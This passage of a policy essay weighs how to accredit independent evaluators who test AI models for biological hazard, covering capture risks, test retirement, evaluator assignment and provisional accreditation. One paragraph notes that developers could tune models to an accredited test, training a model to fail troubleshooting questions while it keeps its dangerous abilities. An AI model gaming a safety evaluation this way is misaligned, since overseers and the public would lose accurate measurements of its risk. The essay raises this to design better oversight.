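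The best argument for accrediting evaluators early is the data it would produce. Committees write method standards from evidence of how different laboratories perform with the same method, and biology has almost no such evidence. Volunteers can collect some of it, but NTI's working group may discuss only public information, and NIST's programme compares models rather than evaluators. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes that programme as using blind datasets. An accreditation body could require evaluators to take part in comparisons to keep their certificates, and could see results they would never publish. The data would have one serious limit, because evaluators can agree closely on a score that has little to do with danger.

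### The case for waiting

Scholl's main worry in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* is false assurance. He compares licensed AI verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could switch to a more compliant agency if one resisted. The agencies had government recognition, and the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. He adds that AI buyers may not demand strictness either, because much of the harm would fall on other people, whereas someone who buys a building at least wants it not to burn down.

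The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly constructed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

Limiting the scope of accreditation only partly prevents it from being misread. A regulator or an insurer will probably read the scope, but many members of the public will see only the word "accredited", as happened with voting machines. A stronger reason to accredit evaluators now is that companies already offer this kind of assurance without any accreditation. The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessors, but Desai notes that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Refusing to accredit anyone would leave that arrangement in place.

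Officials may also find it hard to retire a weak test, because evaluators will have paid to validate it, customers will have written it into contracts, and regulators will have cited it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they order an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. A scheme could counter this by setting out in advance when a test must be retired. In the item response model described earlier, a question that a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly provides only about a third of the maximum information. A rule might therefore remove a question set from every scope once the best public model scores above 90%, without anyone having to admit that the test had been a mistake.

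Developers could tune models to the accredited test, and a scope that names one version of one question set makes this easier. Tuning does less damage to a refusal benchmark, because training a model to refuse the kinds of request it contains at least partly serves the benchmark's purpose. Training a model to fail troubleshooting questions, however, may leave its other dangerous abilities intact. Private questions and holdout sets help against tuning, and a flexible scope lets evaluators replace questions often, though this makes results somewhat harder to compare over time.

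Of the objections, the legal effect of a certificate worries me most. If courts treated the sample evaluator's report as proof of reasonable care, two measurements would protect a developer even though they do not establish whether releasing the model was safe. Under California's SB 813 an audit can be relevant to a lawsuit without deciding it, and a legislature could go further and limit the certificate's use to the facts it lists. A developer could then use the report to show that it had a competent measurement of its model's troubleshooting ability, and a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer knew the score was high when it released the model. The near-complete shield that Hopkins and colleagues hope for depends on the judgement about hazard, and lawmakers should not grant it before an accreditation body can assess that judgement.

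### Who assigns, licenses and renews

Several proposals would change who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from companies that opt in, and assigns auditors to audits. Its researchers think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they would rather have the government oversee private auditors than rely on agencies for neutral testing. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

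Assignment would greatly reduce shopping for a lenient verdict. In the earlier example of six verifiers, a developer's chance of getting a worrying model cleared would fall from 62% to 15%, provided it couldn't reject its assigned verifier and ask for another. Scholl objects that random assignment also destroys the competition that is supposed to improve testing. A clearinghouse could keep some of that competition by sending more work to evaluators that do better in the elicitation rounds. But in biology the clearinghouse might have only a few qualified evaluators to choose from, and because the fees are optional, a developer that disliked its assignments could leave.

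Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a less ambitious version, a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would need no new federal body. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and strong security, and keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. For biology, the list could begin with the two lines in the sample scope.

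The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes giving private auditors more power. The government would define the safety outcomes it wants and license technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on leading models, supported by NIST or CAISI standards. The United States would later extend the system abroad through treaties. Outcome-based rules let auditors change their methods freely, but without an agreed hazard test, auditors would also have to interpret the outcomes themselves. If the outcome were "no significant help to novices", each auditor would have to decide alone what counted as significant. An outcome such as "refuses at least 95% of prompts on an approved set" would be enforceable now, but would protect much less than the Belfer Center intends.

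In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators that would also advise governments. It would set standards quickly, accredit each evaluator for specific kinds of risk, and assign evaluations according to evaluators' strengths. Accreditation by kind of risk suits biology, since an evaluator skilled in testing for deception may know little virology. But each evaluator would also recommend approving or rejecting the model, which again requires the judgement about hazard. The consortium might conceal evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators could reject a model without risking future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that this is realistic because the two groups know each other so well, and in biology the groups are even smaller. Their incomplete list of outside evaluators in September 2023 had six names, and only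 RAND's entry mentioned biological risk.

A scheme could also start with provisional accreditation, as one for AI agents already has. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a standard for agents in 2025 and accredits the firms that audit against it. In the summer of 2026 it gave provisional status to Sensiba, an accounting firm, while a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched Sensiba work, was under way. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had full accreditation after auditing a customer service company under AIUC's scrutiny. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests itself, so it does not separate these roles as NVLAP and UKAS do. The sequence is still worth copying, because the firm had to do the work in front of an observer before it received full status.

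For biology, a witnessed test could lead to accreditation for 12 months, the term Singapore has chosen. Each line on the scope would have its own end date, so the troubleshooting line could lapse without closing the whole scheme. An evaluator would renew a line by taking part in two elicitation rounds a year and reporting what happened when it retested older models with newer methods. The scheme's end would then not depend on when a validated hazard test arrives, which nobody can predict. Officials would still be tempted to extend a line when too few evaluators had met the conditions, so the rules should make expiry automatic.

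The programme would have to organise the rounds itself, because ILAC's rules do not require evaluators to join a scheme that does not exist yet. The accreditation body would therefore need to pay for a reference model and run at least one trial round before issuing the first certificate.
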